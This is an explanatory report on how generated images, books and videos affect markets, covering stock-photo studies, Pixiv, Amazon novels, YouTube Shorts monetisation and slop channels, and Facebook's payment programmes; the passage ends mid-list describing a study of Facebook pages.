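The three libraries' experiences suggest that buyers making their own pictures threaten stock sales more than contributors' uploads do. Buyers can do this whatever a library allows in its catalogue. By September 2026 people were making about 430 million images a day with OpenAI's tools, according to company figures that EliteContentMarketer cites. That daily total is larger than the number of generated images on Adobe Stock in April 2025. Most of those daily images would not have replaced a stock picture, but even a small fraction could take many sales.

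The CMA at first worried that the planned merger of Getty and Shutterstock would reduce competition in stock pictures. By May 2026 it had concluded that it would not, because Adobe and Canva were strong rivals and customers could also generate their own pictures. A quarter of the customers it surveyed expected to use generative AI considerably more over the next two years.

The CMA still required the companies to sell Shutterstock's news-picture business, where it found that customers had few alternatives. Getty ended the merger agreement instead (CMA, *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans*, 7 July 2026), so the companies remain separate and each sets its own rules for generated images.

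## What generated images did to sellers and buyers in one marketplace

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a marketplace where some categories were open to generated images and others were closed. Comparing these categories is a better way to test how much photographers lose when a library admits generated images. The revenue of Adobe Stock, Shutterstock and Getty can't show this, because customers were learning to make their own pictures at the same time.

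Goldberg and Lam don't name the marketplace, but they describe a library of almost half a billion images and videos that sets one price for all its pictures, pays sellers 33% and has its own image generator. In December 2022 it announced that it would admit generated images if sellers labelled them. These details all fit Adobe Stock. Goldberg and Lam say the policy took effect six months after the announcement.

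### Open and closed categories

The marketplace banned generated images of real brands, mainly because of copyright concerns. A search for "Starbucks" therefore still returned human-made images, while a search for "tennis ball" could now also return generated ones. Goldberg and Lam collected the images under 1,841 narrow search terms, 395 of them brands, and treated each term as a small market. Their data cover about 3.3 million images by 62,000 sellers over 32 months.

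Their method, called difference-in-differences, uses the brand categories to estimate what would have happened in the open categories without the new policy. Suppose uploads rise from 40 to 44 a month in a brand category and from 40 to 88 in an open one. The open category would presumably have reached 44 anyway, so the policy doubled its uploads.

This comparison is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the policy. They moved similarly in the year before it, but their sales rates differed. In the brand categories, 82% of new pictures sold, compared with 24% in the others.

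For the method to work, the policy must also have no effect on the brand categories, which is harder to guarantee. Buyers subscribe for a set number of pictures a month, so a buyer who downloads an extra generated picture of a tennis ball may have no downloads left for a picture of a Starbucks shopfront. Sales in the brand categories would then fall, and the method would overstate growth in the open ones. Goldberg and Lam got similar results when they compared open categories with brand categories whose pictures looked very different. But this doesn't rule out the problem, because subscribers can use their monthly downloads on any picture.

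### More images and fewer human-made sales

Goldberg presented a revised version of the study in May 2026. Its abstract, in the Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026), gives somewhat different estimates:

| Monthly change in open categories | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| All new images | +119% | +136% |
| New human-made images | −20% | −15% |
| All active sellers | +89% | +47% |
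| Active sellers of human-made images | −22% | −29% |
| All sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of human-made images | −32% | −28% |

The 2025 figures cover the period from the seventh month after the announcement onward, and several are calculated from estimates on a logarithmic scale. *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) and Goldberg and Lam's introduction both report 78% more images and 39% more sales, but those are the logarithmic estimates, not converted to percentage changes. An estimate of 0.786 means that uploads were e^0.786 ≈ 2.19 times as high, an increase of 119%.

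The 22% fall in sellers of human-made images includes people who switched to a generator or uploaded less often, as well as those who left, because Goldberg and Lam counted a photographer as active only in months when they uploaded a human-made picture. Uploads of human-made pictures were already 14% lower in the six months after the announcement, although few generated images had yet appeared in these categories. Some photographers may have given up in anticipation. One complained on a forum that an AI user could "generate hundred images no problem".

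Each new picture also became less likely to sell. A human-made picture's chance of selling fell by 5.6 percentage points, from roughly 24% to 18%. At about $1 a download, a new photograph's expected income from a first sale would fall from 24 cents to about 18 cents. The drop matters most to photographers who have to pay for travel or a model.

Goldberg told Waikar that "the good ones stay and the bad ones leave." The evidence is that the remaining human-made pictures scored slightly higher for quality. The score is a prediction of whether a picture will sell, made by software trained on pictures from before the policy, so pictures that resemble what used to sell score higher. Goldberg and Lam also infer that the sellers who left included artists with a substantial share of the market, because human-made sales became more concentrated, going from the equivalent of about seven equal-sized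 sellers in a category to about five.

The benefit to buyers is uncertain too. In the 2025 version, pictures in open categories became about 6% more varied by the main measure, though the introduction gives 28–35%. The 2026 abstract is less favourable, reporting that generated images cluster closely together, which may limit their value, while human sellers have moved into niches. It reports a 10% rise in overall quality, compared with about 1% in the earlier results, so this estimate depends heavily on how Goldberg and Lam measure quality.

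### Crowding out and market expansion

Generated images crowd out human sellers when the competition makes those sellers sell less or stop selling. The market expands when total sales grow. Both can happen at once. A photographer's income depends on how many sales still go to human-made pictures.

Imagine a category with ten equally popular photographers, whose pictures sell 100 times a month between them at a royalty of $1:

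| Situation | All sales | Human-made sales | Each photographer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before generated images | 100 | 100 | $10 |
| Same number of buyers | 100 | 60 | $6 |
| More buyers, who mostly choose generated images | 150 | 70 | $7 |
| More buyers, who choose both kinds | 150 | 110 | $11 |

If the number of buyers is fixed, each sale of a generated image replaces a sale of a photographer's image. If the wider choice attracts more buyers, photographers can earn more than before, but only if sales of human-made images rise above the original 100. Every photographer could earn less even if the market grew by half.

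The real marketplace resembled the third row. Under the 2025 estimates, 100 sales became 148, including 68 of human-made pictures. Under the 2026 estimates, they became 182, including 72 of human-made pictures. The ten photographers would have earned $6.80 or $7.20 each. Between a quarter and two-fifths of the sales of generated pictures replaced sales of human-made ones, and the rest were additional.

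If some photographers leave, the others share the remaining sales. By the 2025 estimates, those still active would each have sold about 12% less on average. By the 2026 estimates, their average would hardly have changed, because the number of sellers fell by about the same percentage as their total sales. But if the weaker sellers left, as Goldberg suggests, the average should have risen. An unchanged average would therefore mean that stronger sellers lost income too.

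Expansion here means that more pictures sold, not necessarily that the marketplace gained customers. Goldberg and Lam could not observe individual buyers. A subscriber who uses eight of ten monthly downloads instead of six adds two sales without paying the marketplace any more.

### Niches and pictures of people

Most of Goldberg and Lam's sales estimates go against their warning that small niche markets are particularly at risk. Sales of human-made pictures fell by about 23% in the smaller categories and 38% in the larger ones, while total sales grew by 63% and 35%, respectively. Only one result supports the warning, a larger drop in a human-made picture's chance of selling in the smaller categories.

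They also suggest that the rule requiring signed releases for pictures of people may help human photographers, because a release may be harder to get for a generated face that resembles a real person. Uploads of human-made pictures did fall less in categories mainly of people (17%) than in other categories (23%). But sales of human-made pictures fell by a little over 30% in both, so the rule may have kept photographers uploading without protecting their income.

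### Objections to the estimates

Goldberg and Lam could see whether a picture had ever sold, but not when or how often. A picture that sold 500 times counted the same as one that sold once, so the results could miss large changes in the income from bestsellers. They also assumed that every sale happened in the month the picture was uploaded. When they spread sales over later months instead, the estimated growth in total sales fell from 48% to 13%, while the estimated drop in sales of human-made pictures stayed at about a third. The evidence that generated pictures crowded out human-made ones is therefore stronger than the evidence that total sales grew a lot.

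The results also depend on sellers' labels. Goldberg and Lam trust these because the marketplace checks for AI use and suspends people who lie, and because a generated picture sells for the same price as any other. But some buyers filter out generated images, so sellers can gain sales by hiding a picture's origin. If generated images passed as human-made, photographers lost more than estimated.

The data end about a year and a half after the announcement, and generators have improved greatly since. Goldberg and Lam thought it unlikely that many buyers would make their own pictures, because the library offers a reputable source and clear rights. If the marketplace is Adobe Stock, its later results cast doubt on that prediction, since Adobe's stock business has declined faster than the company expected.

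The estimates also exclude costs outside the marketplace, such as photographers' lost commissions or the use of their work to train generators. Evidence on artists' employment more broadly is mixed. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* reports weaker job growth in 2023 for the more exposed artistic occupations, but only in some of its estimates, and concludes that artists' tasks were changing more than their jobs were disappearing.

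### Illustrators on Pixiv

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art. In October 2022, NovelAI launched an image generator that was good at this style but could not keep a character consistent from one comic panel to the next. The following month, about 22% of new illustrations were AI-generated, compared with 4% of comics. The researchers could therefore use comic artists as the comparison group for illustrators.

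Over the next six months, established illustrators uploaded 10.1% less than they otherwise would have, and those who mostly linked their posts to shops or paid subscriptions uploaded 14.3% less. Their illustrations also attracted fewer bookmarks, and both uploads and bookmarks fell more for the fictional franchises with the most generated images. These results are consistent with Goldberg and Lam's findings on crowding out. Kim and colleagues did not measure sales, but illustrators on Pixiv earn money by turning viewers into paying subscribers, so the loss of attention probably reduced their income.

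Fewer than 0.5% of the established artists switched to mainly posting generated images. Newcomers made most of these images, and the illustrators among these newcomers averaged 15 posts a month, about ten times as many as established illustrators. If stock libraries follow the same pattern, most of the income from generated images goes to new sellers rather than to photographers who switched to making them.

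Kim and colleagues also give a reason to treat the marketplace percentages with care. Goldberg and Lam added one to every monthly count before taking logarithms so that they could include months with no sales, but this makes the results hard to interpret as percentages. Kim and colleagues used Poisson regression, which handles zeros directly. When Goldberg and Lam used Poisson regression as a check, the estimated loss of human-made sales rose from 32% to 41%.

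Neither group could study what happens when prices fall. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, studied this on a Chinese platform where clients commission art. Average prices fell by 64%, but orders rose by 121% and revenue by 56%. These figures cannot all cover the same set of orders, because 121% more orders at a 64% lower average price would reduce revenue by a fifth. Still, they suggest that cheap generation can enlarge a market by lowering prices as well as by widening choice.

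### Self-published novels

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) matched the text of 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon with daily sales records. Novels in which a detector attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI made up 20% of the titles and 12.1% of sales. That share of sales is far above generated music's 1–3% share of streams on Deezer.

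The number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold from early 2023 to early 2026, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. These figures exaggerate the fall in revenue per title because the sample contains only books published since January 2023. The count of titles therefore starts near zero and accumulates, and older books usually sell less. It is fairer to compare revenue from each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale. By that measure, average revenue for books without AI text fell between 2023 and 2025 in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35% in the eighth, fantasy and horror, where AI-written books arrived last and were least common.

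That pattern fits crowding out, but the researchers had no group of books closed to AI competition, so they cannot rule out other causes. Their results may still matter in court, because US judges deciding whether AI training is fair use consider its effect on the market for the original works. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria said that dilution of this kind could decide such a case, but he had no evidence of it.

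Monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) partly disagree about crowding out. In *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, they found that readers gained only modestly, and that authors who were already publishing kept up their output of books without AI text. This could still be consistent with the fall in revenue, since an author can publish as many novels as before and earn less from each.

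## YouTube: the share of generated Shorts and what they earn

*Explaining Shorts* (Rijo, 2026) describes YouTube Shorts as vertical or square videos of up to three minutes, shown in a full-screen feed that viewers swipe through, with advertisements between the clips. Viewers mostly watch whatever comes next, so a generated Short can earn money without anyone having looked for it, whereas people who use a stock library or a bookshop choose each item they pay for.

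### Kapwing's survey of leading channels

The most widely quoted figures on generated Shorts come from Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software. Its *AI Slop Report*, published in November 2025 with data from October, surveys leading channels in each country and tests what a new account sees.

For the survey, Kapwing went through the top 100 trending channels in every country and picked out those it judged to be AI slop, which it defines as careless, low-quality generated content meant to farm views and subscriptions or sway political opinion. It then looked up each channel on Social Blade, a site that collects public view and subscriber counts and estimates income from them.

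Pakistan's top 100 channels included 20 slop channels, Egypt's 14, South Korea's 11, the United States' nine and Spain's eight. Spain's eight had the most combined subscribers, 20.2 million, and South Korea's 11 had the most combined views, 8.45 billion. The most-viewed slop channel was India's Bandar Apna Dost, with 2.07 billion views for more than 500 videos of a realistic monkey in human situations. South Korea's Three Minutes Wisdom had 2.02 billion views for 140 videos, typically of wild animals losing to cute pets.

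News reports also give worldwide totals that do not appear in Kapwing's published study. According to RTTNews' *Study Finds Over 20% Of Videos Shown To New YouTube Users*, 278 of the 15,000 channels published nothing but slop. Together they had 63 billion views, 221 million subscribers and an estimated income of $117 million a year. Jordan News' *Study* attributes the same totals to The Guardian. These totals are compatible with the published figures, since the five countries above account for 62 of the 278 channels. On average, fewer than two of a country's top 100 channels were slop, so Pakistan was exceptional.

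The income figures are the weakest part of the survey. Kapwing estimated that Bandar Apna Dost earned $4.25 million a year and Three Minutes Wisdom $4.04 million. Both estimates work out to about $2 per thousand views, although one channel is Indian and the other South Korean, and advertisers pay very different prices in different countries. Kapwing used the midpoint of Social Blade's range, which is based on an average rate, not the channels' accounts. Kapwing also could not tell whether YouTube was paying the channels, and wrote that they may be making millions "if they're monetizing their views."

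### A new account's first 500 Shorts

Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and classified the first 500 Shorts in its feed. It counted 104 as AI-generated (21%) and 165 as "brainrot" (33%). Kapwing uses "brainrot" for compulsive, nonsensical videos that are often, but not necessarily, AI-generated, so the 33% is not an estimate of the AI-generated share. Neither kind appeared among the first 16 videos.

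Kapwing's test measured what YouTube recommended to one account with no viewing history, not the AI-generated share of uploads or of the whole catalogue. It therefore cannot show what Jordan News claimed in its headline about the result, "20% of YouTube Videos Are AI-Generated".

Even if the 500 Shorts had been a random sample, sampling error would leave a range of about 17% to 24%. They were not random, because the feed responds to what a person watches. A researcher who pauses on a strange video to decide whether it is generated may be shown more like it. Using several accounts in different countries and swiping at a fixed speed would have given a much better estimate. Kapwing's staff also classified the videos by eye, so they probably missed some convincing ones and may have mistaken some ordinary computer animation for AI.

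There is also reason to doubt that regular viewers see as many generated Shorts as a new account does. In August 2026 YouTube said Shorts got over 200 billion views a day. If 21% of those went to generated videos, they would get 42 billion views a day, and in a day and a half they would match all the views the 278 leading slop channels had ever collected. So either a very large number of smaller channels get nearly all the views of generated Shorts, or a new account sees far more of them than most people do, or both.

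Kapwing's commercial interest is less clear than Deezer's. It does not sell a detector, but its customers make videos, and a striking figure brings it publicity. The study also calls the people behind these channels "sloppers".

### Other counts of generated videos

In an earlier Guardian article, *AI-created videos are flooding YouTube, experts say*, Bharadia (2025) found that nine of the 100 fastest-growing channels in July 2025 showed only generated videos. This share is much higher than Kapwing's 2%, but new kinds of channels tend to make up more of a ranking by growth than of a ranking by size.

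*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) reports that in May 2025, four of the ten YouTube channels with the most subscribers used AI-generated material in every video, and that some showed signs of artificially inflated growth. The ranking was probably of subscribers gained that month rather than total subscribers. Five months later, the most-subscribed slop channel Kapwing could find, the Spanish-language Cuentos Facinantes, had 5.95 million subscribers, far too few for YouTube's top ten.

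Newer studies cover only parts of YouTube:

- Search Engine Journal describes a peer-reviewed study of more than 1,000 biomedical education videos on YouTube and TikTok, in which researchers could identify 57, or 5.3%, as AI-generated.
- DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) traced a network of more than two dozen channels with synthetic newsreaders and machine-written scripts. One of them reported in January that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv in Ukraine, which never happened.
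- Kapwing tested TikTok in June 2026 with a much larger sample of 10,742 videos. Constantin (2026), in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, gives the result as three times the rate on Shorts. That matches the 21% from 2025, so the comparison probably reuses the old YouTube figure.

The 5.3% and 21% figures are compatible because the first covers videos people search for, such as those about the heart, and the second covers Shorts that YouTube shows people as they swipe.

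### How YouTube divides the money from Shorts

An advertisement in the Shorts feed runs between two videos by different people, so YouTube cannot simply credit it to one of them. YouTube divides the money in four steps:

1. It adds up the month's revenue from advertisements between Shorts.
2. It takes out the cost of music. All the revenue associated with a Short that has no music goes into the Creator Pool. If the Short uses one track, half goes to music licensing, and if it uses two, two thirds does.
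3. It divides the Creator Pool within each country according to each uploader's share of eligible views.
4. It pays the uploader 45% of that allocation and keeps the rest.

YouTube illustrates this with a hypothetical country where Shorts get 100 million views and bring in £100,000. A fifth of the Shorts use one track, so £10,000 goes to music and £90,000 to the Creator Pool. An uploader with one million views is allocated 1% of the pool, or £900, and receives 45% of that, or £405.

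The uploader gets £405 whether or not their own Short contains music. Everyone in the pool shares the cost of music, so an uploader who adds a hit song to every generated video pays no more than one who uses no music.

When calculating payments for Shorts, YouTube counts only eligible "engaged views". It excludes views by bots, of unedited clips from other people's work, and of videos that break its guidelines for advertisers. The public view count, which Kapwing used, can therefore be higher than the number of views that earn money.

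Sharing a pool harms other uploaders less on Shorts than in music, where extra streams dilute a fixed sum. When people spend extra time watching generated Shorts, they also see more advertisements, so the pool grows roughly in step with the views. Other uploaders lose mainly when people watch generated Shorts instead of theirs. However, extra views do dilute the pool of money from YouTube Premium, a subscription without advertisements, as extra streams do in music.

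### The threshold for being paid

Uploaders earn nothing from advertisements until YouTube admits them to its Partner Program. YouTube currently requires 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of viewing in twelve months or 10 million Shorts views in 90 days. Viewing in the Shorts feed does not count towards the 4,000 hours.

YouTube will double both entry requirements for new applicants to its Partner Program on 1 February 2027, to 8,000 watch hours or 20 million Shorts views, according to The Next Web's *YouTube just doubled the price of admission to its Partner Program*. The three million existing members will stay in the program. From the same day, however, members will need 10 million Shorts views over the previous 90 days to earn anything from the Creator Pool in a given month.

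### From views to profit

YouTube's example gives revenue per thousand views (RPM) of 40.5 pence. Its numbers are hypothetical and real rates may differ, but it is a better guide to Shorts than an average across Shorts and long videos. At that rate, Bandar Apna Dost's 2.07 billion views would have earned about £840,000, roughly a quarter of Kapwing's estimate.

The number of views needed to cover the cost of a video is

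**break-even views = cost of the video ÷ RPM × 1,000**

If a generated Short costs £2 (an invented figure that includes discarded clips), it breaks even at about 4,900 views. A Short that costs £100 to film needs about 247,000.

Now suppose a member of the Partner Program posts 300 such Shorts in 90 days, at a cost of £600, and that views stay steady from one quarter to the next:

| Views in 90 days | Income at 40.5p per thousand | Result now | Result from February 2027 |
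|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | £405 | £195 loss | £600 loss |
| 5 million | £2,025 | £1,425 profit | £600 loss |
| 9.9 million | £4,010 | £3,410 profit | £600 loss |
| 10 million | £4,050 | £3,450 profit | £3,450 profit |

The batch now breaks even at about 1.5 million views. Under the new rule it has to reach 10 million, or an average of 33,000 per Short. The table leaves out other payments that YouTube has promised to channels below the minimum, such as bonuses for selling products.

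The new minimum will remove the income of many small slop channels, but it could be harder on people who make a few good videos. Spotify's threshold of 1,000 streams applies to each track, whereas YouTube's applies to the whole channel, so an uploader can reach it by posting many videos. A channel with 300 generated Shorts would qualify if each got 34,000 views. Someone who films one Short a week and gets half a million views on each would have only 6.5 million after 13 weeks and earn nothing from the pool.

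On the other hand, the thresholds make it more expensive to lose a channel. YouTube does not pay for Shorts views that came before a channel joined the revenue-sharing scheme. A mass uploader who has to start again would need 20 million unpaid views, worth £8,100 at the example's rate, before a replacement channel earned anything. That should deter mass uploaders from replacing channels as fast as YouTube closes them.

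### Audience country and video length

YouTube divides the pool country by country, so an uploader's income depends on where the viewers are. If advertisers in another country spent a fifth as much per view as in YouTube's example, a million views there would earn the uploader £81, and a Short that cost £2 to make would need nearly 25,000 views to break even.

The rate does not depend on where the uploader lives. The Decoder cites the journalist Max Read, who says that most slop producers come from middle-income countries such as India, Kenya, Brazil and Vietnam, where median wages are lower than what a channel might earn. These producers do best with an audience in a rich country. Animal videos need little or no translation, which may be one reason there are so many.

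Longer videos earn money differently. Their uploaders receive 55% of the revenue from advertisements on the video itself, and the hours people spend watching count towards entry to the Partner Program. 404 Media found many generated history videos meant for people falling asleep, almost all more than three hours long. About 1,333 full plays of a three-hour video meet the 4,000-hour requirement, and about 2,700 will be enough after it doubles. Channels can instead qualify with 10 million views of Shorts, or 20 million after the doubling.

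YouTube also divides its Premium money partly by watch time, so a three-hour generated history video may earn more from a subscriber who sleeps through it than a historian's ten-minute lecture earns from one who watches it. Long videos cost more to generate than Shorts, but a slideshow with a synthetic voice needs far less moving footage than its length suggests.

### What YouTube forbids

YouTube has never banned generated videos. Its rules mostly concern which channels it will pay:

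| Date | Change | What it covers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2025 | "Inauthentic content" rule | Mass-produced or repetitive videos | Whole channel can lose payment |
| 21 January 2026 | Chief executive's annual letter | Low-quality AI content | A promise to reduce its spread |
| 16 July 2026 | Three new categories | Templates, shock videos, AI "experts" | Whole channel can lose payment |
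| October 2026 | Change to Shorts recommendations | Unoriginal Shorts | Fewer views |
| 1 February 2027 | Minimum of 10 million views | Smaller Shorts channels | No share of the Creator Pool |

The July 2025 rule was mainly a new name for YouTube's old rule on "repetitious content". YouTube said the rule covered videos that seemed to be made from a template with little variation, and that such videos had never been eligible for payment. A channel could still earn money if "the average viewer can clearly tell" that its videos differed.

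Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026) quotes a YouTube spokesperson saying that the rules "have not changed" in the July 2026 version either, and that the new text only gives uploaders clearer feedback. The headline of TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) contradicts that claim.

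The wording, at least, is much broader. YouTube now expects each video to offer "creative, educational, or other value", so being different from the last one is no longer enough. Its examples of what falls short now include characters who repeatedly go through the same situation with the same outcome, series about animals in exaggerated distress, unrelated AI clips stitched together to shock, and realistic scenes of a disaster that never happened. It also refuses to pay channels on which an AI persona poses as an expert on health, law, money or politics.

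Several of the leading channels Kapwing identified seem to fit these descriptions closely. Many of Bandar Apna Dost's videos are variations on identical set-ups, and the videos of pets defeating wild animals repeat the same situation and outcome. The network DFRLab identified would break the rules on invented disasters and probably the one on personas.

A generated video can still earn money if it has a story and a character that its maker invented. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, told Wired, in a remark quoted by Kapwing, that a video that is 75% AI-generated is no better or worse than one that is 5% AI-generated. This is close to Spotify's policy of judging conduct rather than tools. It means YouTube doesn't have to detect AI, but its reviewers have to decide whether a video is "unsatisfying", and honest people will disagree about that.

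YouTube requires uploaders to disclose when realistic content is altered or synthetic, according to AdTech Today's *YouTube Updates Monetization Policy to Address Inauthentic Content*. An obvious cartoon needs no disclosure, even if it is fully AI-generated. Viewers who want to avoid all generated videos have no switch like the one Deezer is planning. In *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It*, Oisin (2026) suggests little more than limiting time on Shorts.

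### Whether YouTube enforces its rules

In his January letter, Mohan made "managing AI slop" a priority and promised to build on the systems YouTube already uses against spam and clickbait. He also promised to support good AI content, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling 'AI Slop' Top a Priority in 2026* (2026).

By then, 16 of the 100 most-subscribed slop channels had already gone or were empty, according to Kapwing findings reported by Net Influencer. Together they had 4.7 billion views, 35 million subscribers and an estimated income of $9.8 million a year. If Kapwing's worldwide totals are right, that is about 16% of the slop channels' subscribers, but only 7% of their views and 8% of their income. At the end of January, Tubefilter (2026) put the number gone or empty at 18 or more, including the two with the most subscribers, Cuentos Facinantes and Imperio de Jesus. It said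 the genre remained prevalent.

Eleven of the 16 channels no longer existed, but the other five remained without any videos, so some reports are wrong to say that YouTube terminated all 16. The owners of the five may have deleted the videos themselves. A channel that breaks the payment rules normally loses its income but is not deleted, so YouTube may have deleted the 11 for other offences.

Outsiders can easily count deleted channels but cannot see most demonetisation, because the videos stay up. The closest thing to a measurement concerns misinformation. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* used public signals to infer which channels were earning money, and found that 81% of eligible low-credibility channels appeared to be, compared with 90% of high-credibility ones. Many of the low-credibility channels use no AI, but the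 narrow gap suggests that YouTube's payment rules don't exclude many poor-quality channels.

Disclosure also works badly, at least for misleading videos. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) found that 16.5% of AI-generated misinformation across the platforms it studied carried a visible label. People who intend to deceive are the least likely to label their work, so the labeling rate for AI-generated videos in general is probably higher.

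YouTube's scale partly explains this. Tubefilter reports more than 20 million uploads a day, and watching one minute of each would take over 40,000 people working eight-hour shifts. YouTube pays three million channels, and about 250 full-time reviewers could spend ten minutes on each of them once a year. YouTube's reviewers do roughly this, concentrating on a channel's main theme and its newest and most-watched videos. The payment rules are therefore easier to enforce than a ban on generated videos would be.

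In June 2026 YouTube was testing surveys that asked viewers to identify slop, and people who make videos without appearing on camera complained that stricter enforcement was penalising them too (Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*). They have some reason to worry, because YouTube may stop paying a whole channel if it "cannot clearly tell" that the owner made the content, and a narrator who never appears has less evidence to offer. The surveys would also flag videos that viewers find dull or irritating, whoever made them.

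YouTube has also said it won't recommend unoriginal Shorts, a change that affects reach instead of payment. Romero (2026) reported this on 2 October in *YouTube says Shorts recommendations won't surface unoriginal content*. Few people search for a particular Short, so an uploader could lose nearly all their income from one that isn't recommended. But a generated video doesn't have to copy anyone, so unless YouTube counts a repeated template as unoriginal, the change will mostly affect people who repost other people's clips.

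### Generated videos for children

Small children are an attractive audience for mass uploaders because they watch similar videos many times and are unlikely to notice misshapen hands or a pointless story. Search Engine Journal describes Pouty Frenchie, a Singapore channel about an AI-animated French bulldog in candy forests, set to the sound of children laughing. Kapwing estimates that the channel earns nearly $4 million a year, but this figure is open to the same doubts as its estimates for the other channels.

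In the spring of 2026, about 200 organisations wrote to YouTube and Google about slop in children's videos. Fortune (2026) reports that YouTube was developing AI labels for YouTube Kids, its separate children's app, but gave no date. The company also said that 15 channels named in a Times article were not on YouTube Kids, and that it had removed the videos that broke its child safety rules. Keeping channels off YouTube Kids does not protect children who watch the main YouTube app on a parent's phone.

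Labels would have limited use because most of the youngest viewers cannot read them. They could help parents, but only if YouTube also applied them to cartoons, and its current disclosure rule covers only realistic content.

YouTube's payment rules are stricter for children's videos than for others. A children's video can lose its advertising income if it is hard to follow, which YouTube says is often the result of "mass production or autogeneration", or if it promises to teach colours or numbers and doesn't. A channel that concentrates on such videos can be removed from the Partner Program. These rules were in force before the July 2026 changes, and the organisations evidently did not think they were working.

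No one has counted generated children's videos as Kapwing did with its sample of 500 Shorts, and complaints about particular channels cannot show how much of what children watch is generated. A test using a new account to watch only nursery rhymes would be easy to run and more useful than another general test.

### What YouTube gains and risks

In YouTube's own example, advertisers pay £100,000, of which £10,000 covers music, £40,500 goes to uploaders and £49,500 stays with YouTube. When a Short comes from a channel that is not eligible for payment, the money goes to music licensing or to YouTube. Raising the minimum to 10 million views will therefore increase the amount YouTube can keep, unless it spends the difference on the new bonuses.

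YouTube gains from generated Shorts if they keep people watching longer. It doesn't gain much when they replace human-made ones, because the same advertisements run either way. It loses if they drive people away, or if advertisers pay less because they don't want to appear next to a video of a monkey in distress. In its policy, YouTube warns uploaders that everyone's earnings suffer when advertisers lose trust. YouTube therefore has a commercial reason to remove the most repellent videos, but a much weaker one to act against those that people find pleasant and mindless.

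YouTube also supplies tools for generating videos. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) criticises YouTube and the other large platforms for funding slop through their payment schemes while developing their own generators, including one built into Shorts. People who post videos do seem to want such tools. In a study that YouTube commissioned, nearly two-thirds of them wanted to use AI to insert themselves into their content (Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube shares data on how creators are using AI*). This use is very different from publishing 300 monkey videos a quarter, but the same generator can do both.

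YouTube's payments can also undermine its rules. In October 2026 it began testing a monthly bonus for selected uploaders who post Shorts on a consistent schedule, according to Net Influencer's *YouTube Pilots Monthly Shorts Bonus Program Tied To Upload Consistency And Views* (2026). A regular schedule is easiest to keep with an AI generator.

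## Facebook: payments for widely shared generated posts

Facebook pays for short videos, which it calls reels, and for photos and text posts, but its owner, Meta, chooses which accounts to pay.

### How Facebook came to pay for reach

Meta has paid people for what they post on Facebook since 2017, at first only for longer videos. In 2023 it began moving away from sharing advertising revenue, which is still how YouTube pays for Shorts. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta was testing payments based on the performance of a reel instead of the advertisements around it.

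The Performance Bonus, which began the same year, covered photos, text posts and videos other than reels. According to Net Influencer, it paid for reactions, shares, comments and, most of all, reach (the number of people who saw a post at least once). Members could earn from up to 3,000 posts in each payment period. If a period lasted a month, that allowed about 100 posts a day, which is far easier to produce with an image generator than with a camera.

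Meta originally capped members' monthly earnings. Tubefilter's *Facebook wants to take Performance Bonus earnings to the moon* (2024) reported that Meta was removing the cap, which made a single viral picture worth much more. Tubefilter also reported in its newsletter that Meta was extending the bonus to 16 countries, including the Philippines, Thailand and Indonesia.

In October 2024 Meta merged the bonus programme and two advertising programmes into Facebook Content Monetization. Meta started by inviting a million people who already earned money on Facebook and said that open enrolment would not begin until 2025, according to its *Monetize More Content with Facebook's New Streamlined Program* (2024). The programme was still invitation-only in August 2026, and Meta had published no criteria for invitations, as Cinque (2026) pointed out in *Why Meta is paying for controversial content*.

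Under Meta's *Creator Fast Track* (2026), someone with 100,000 followers on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube can join Facebook's payment program at once and receive $1,000 a month for three months. With a million followers, the payment is $3,000 a month.

### What Meta pays

Facebook paid out nearly $3 billion in 2025, 35% more than the year before. Reels earned 60% of it, leaving about $1.2 billion for photos, text posts and Stories (posts that disappear after a day).

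The money went to around 16.2 million accounts, according to an Australian Broadcasting Corporation investigation described in EMARKETER's *Meta monetization checks keep flowing to pages that break its rules*. That is an average of about $185 per account for the year, or $15 a month. Most accounts presumably earned less than this, because some people earn more than $10,000 a year.

Meta now pays for "qualified views", which exclude repeat views, views of less than five seconds and views of posts that break its payment rules. It shows members their own approximate earnings per 1,000 qualified views but does not publish a general rate or explain how it weighs watch time and engagement.

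Without Meta's payment formula, outsiders can't tell whether generated posts lower other people's pay. If Meta sets a fixed budget, extra views of generated posts lower everyone's rate per view, as extra streams do in a music royalty pool. If Meta sets a fixed rate, it pays for the extra views, and other people lose money only when viewers look at generated posts instead of theirs.

### The 120 pages that DiResta and Goldstein studied

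In March 2024 DiResta and Goldstein (2024), in *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth*, described 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 generated images. They found the pages in four ways:

- They searched for captions that many pages had copied, such as "Made it with my own hands."
- They looked for other pages connected to the ones they had found.
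- They checked pages that Facebook users had publicly accused of posting generated images.
- They followed up images that Facebook recommended to them.

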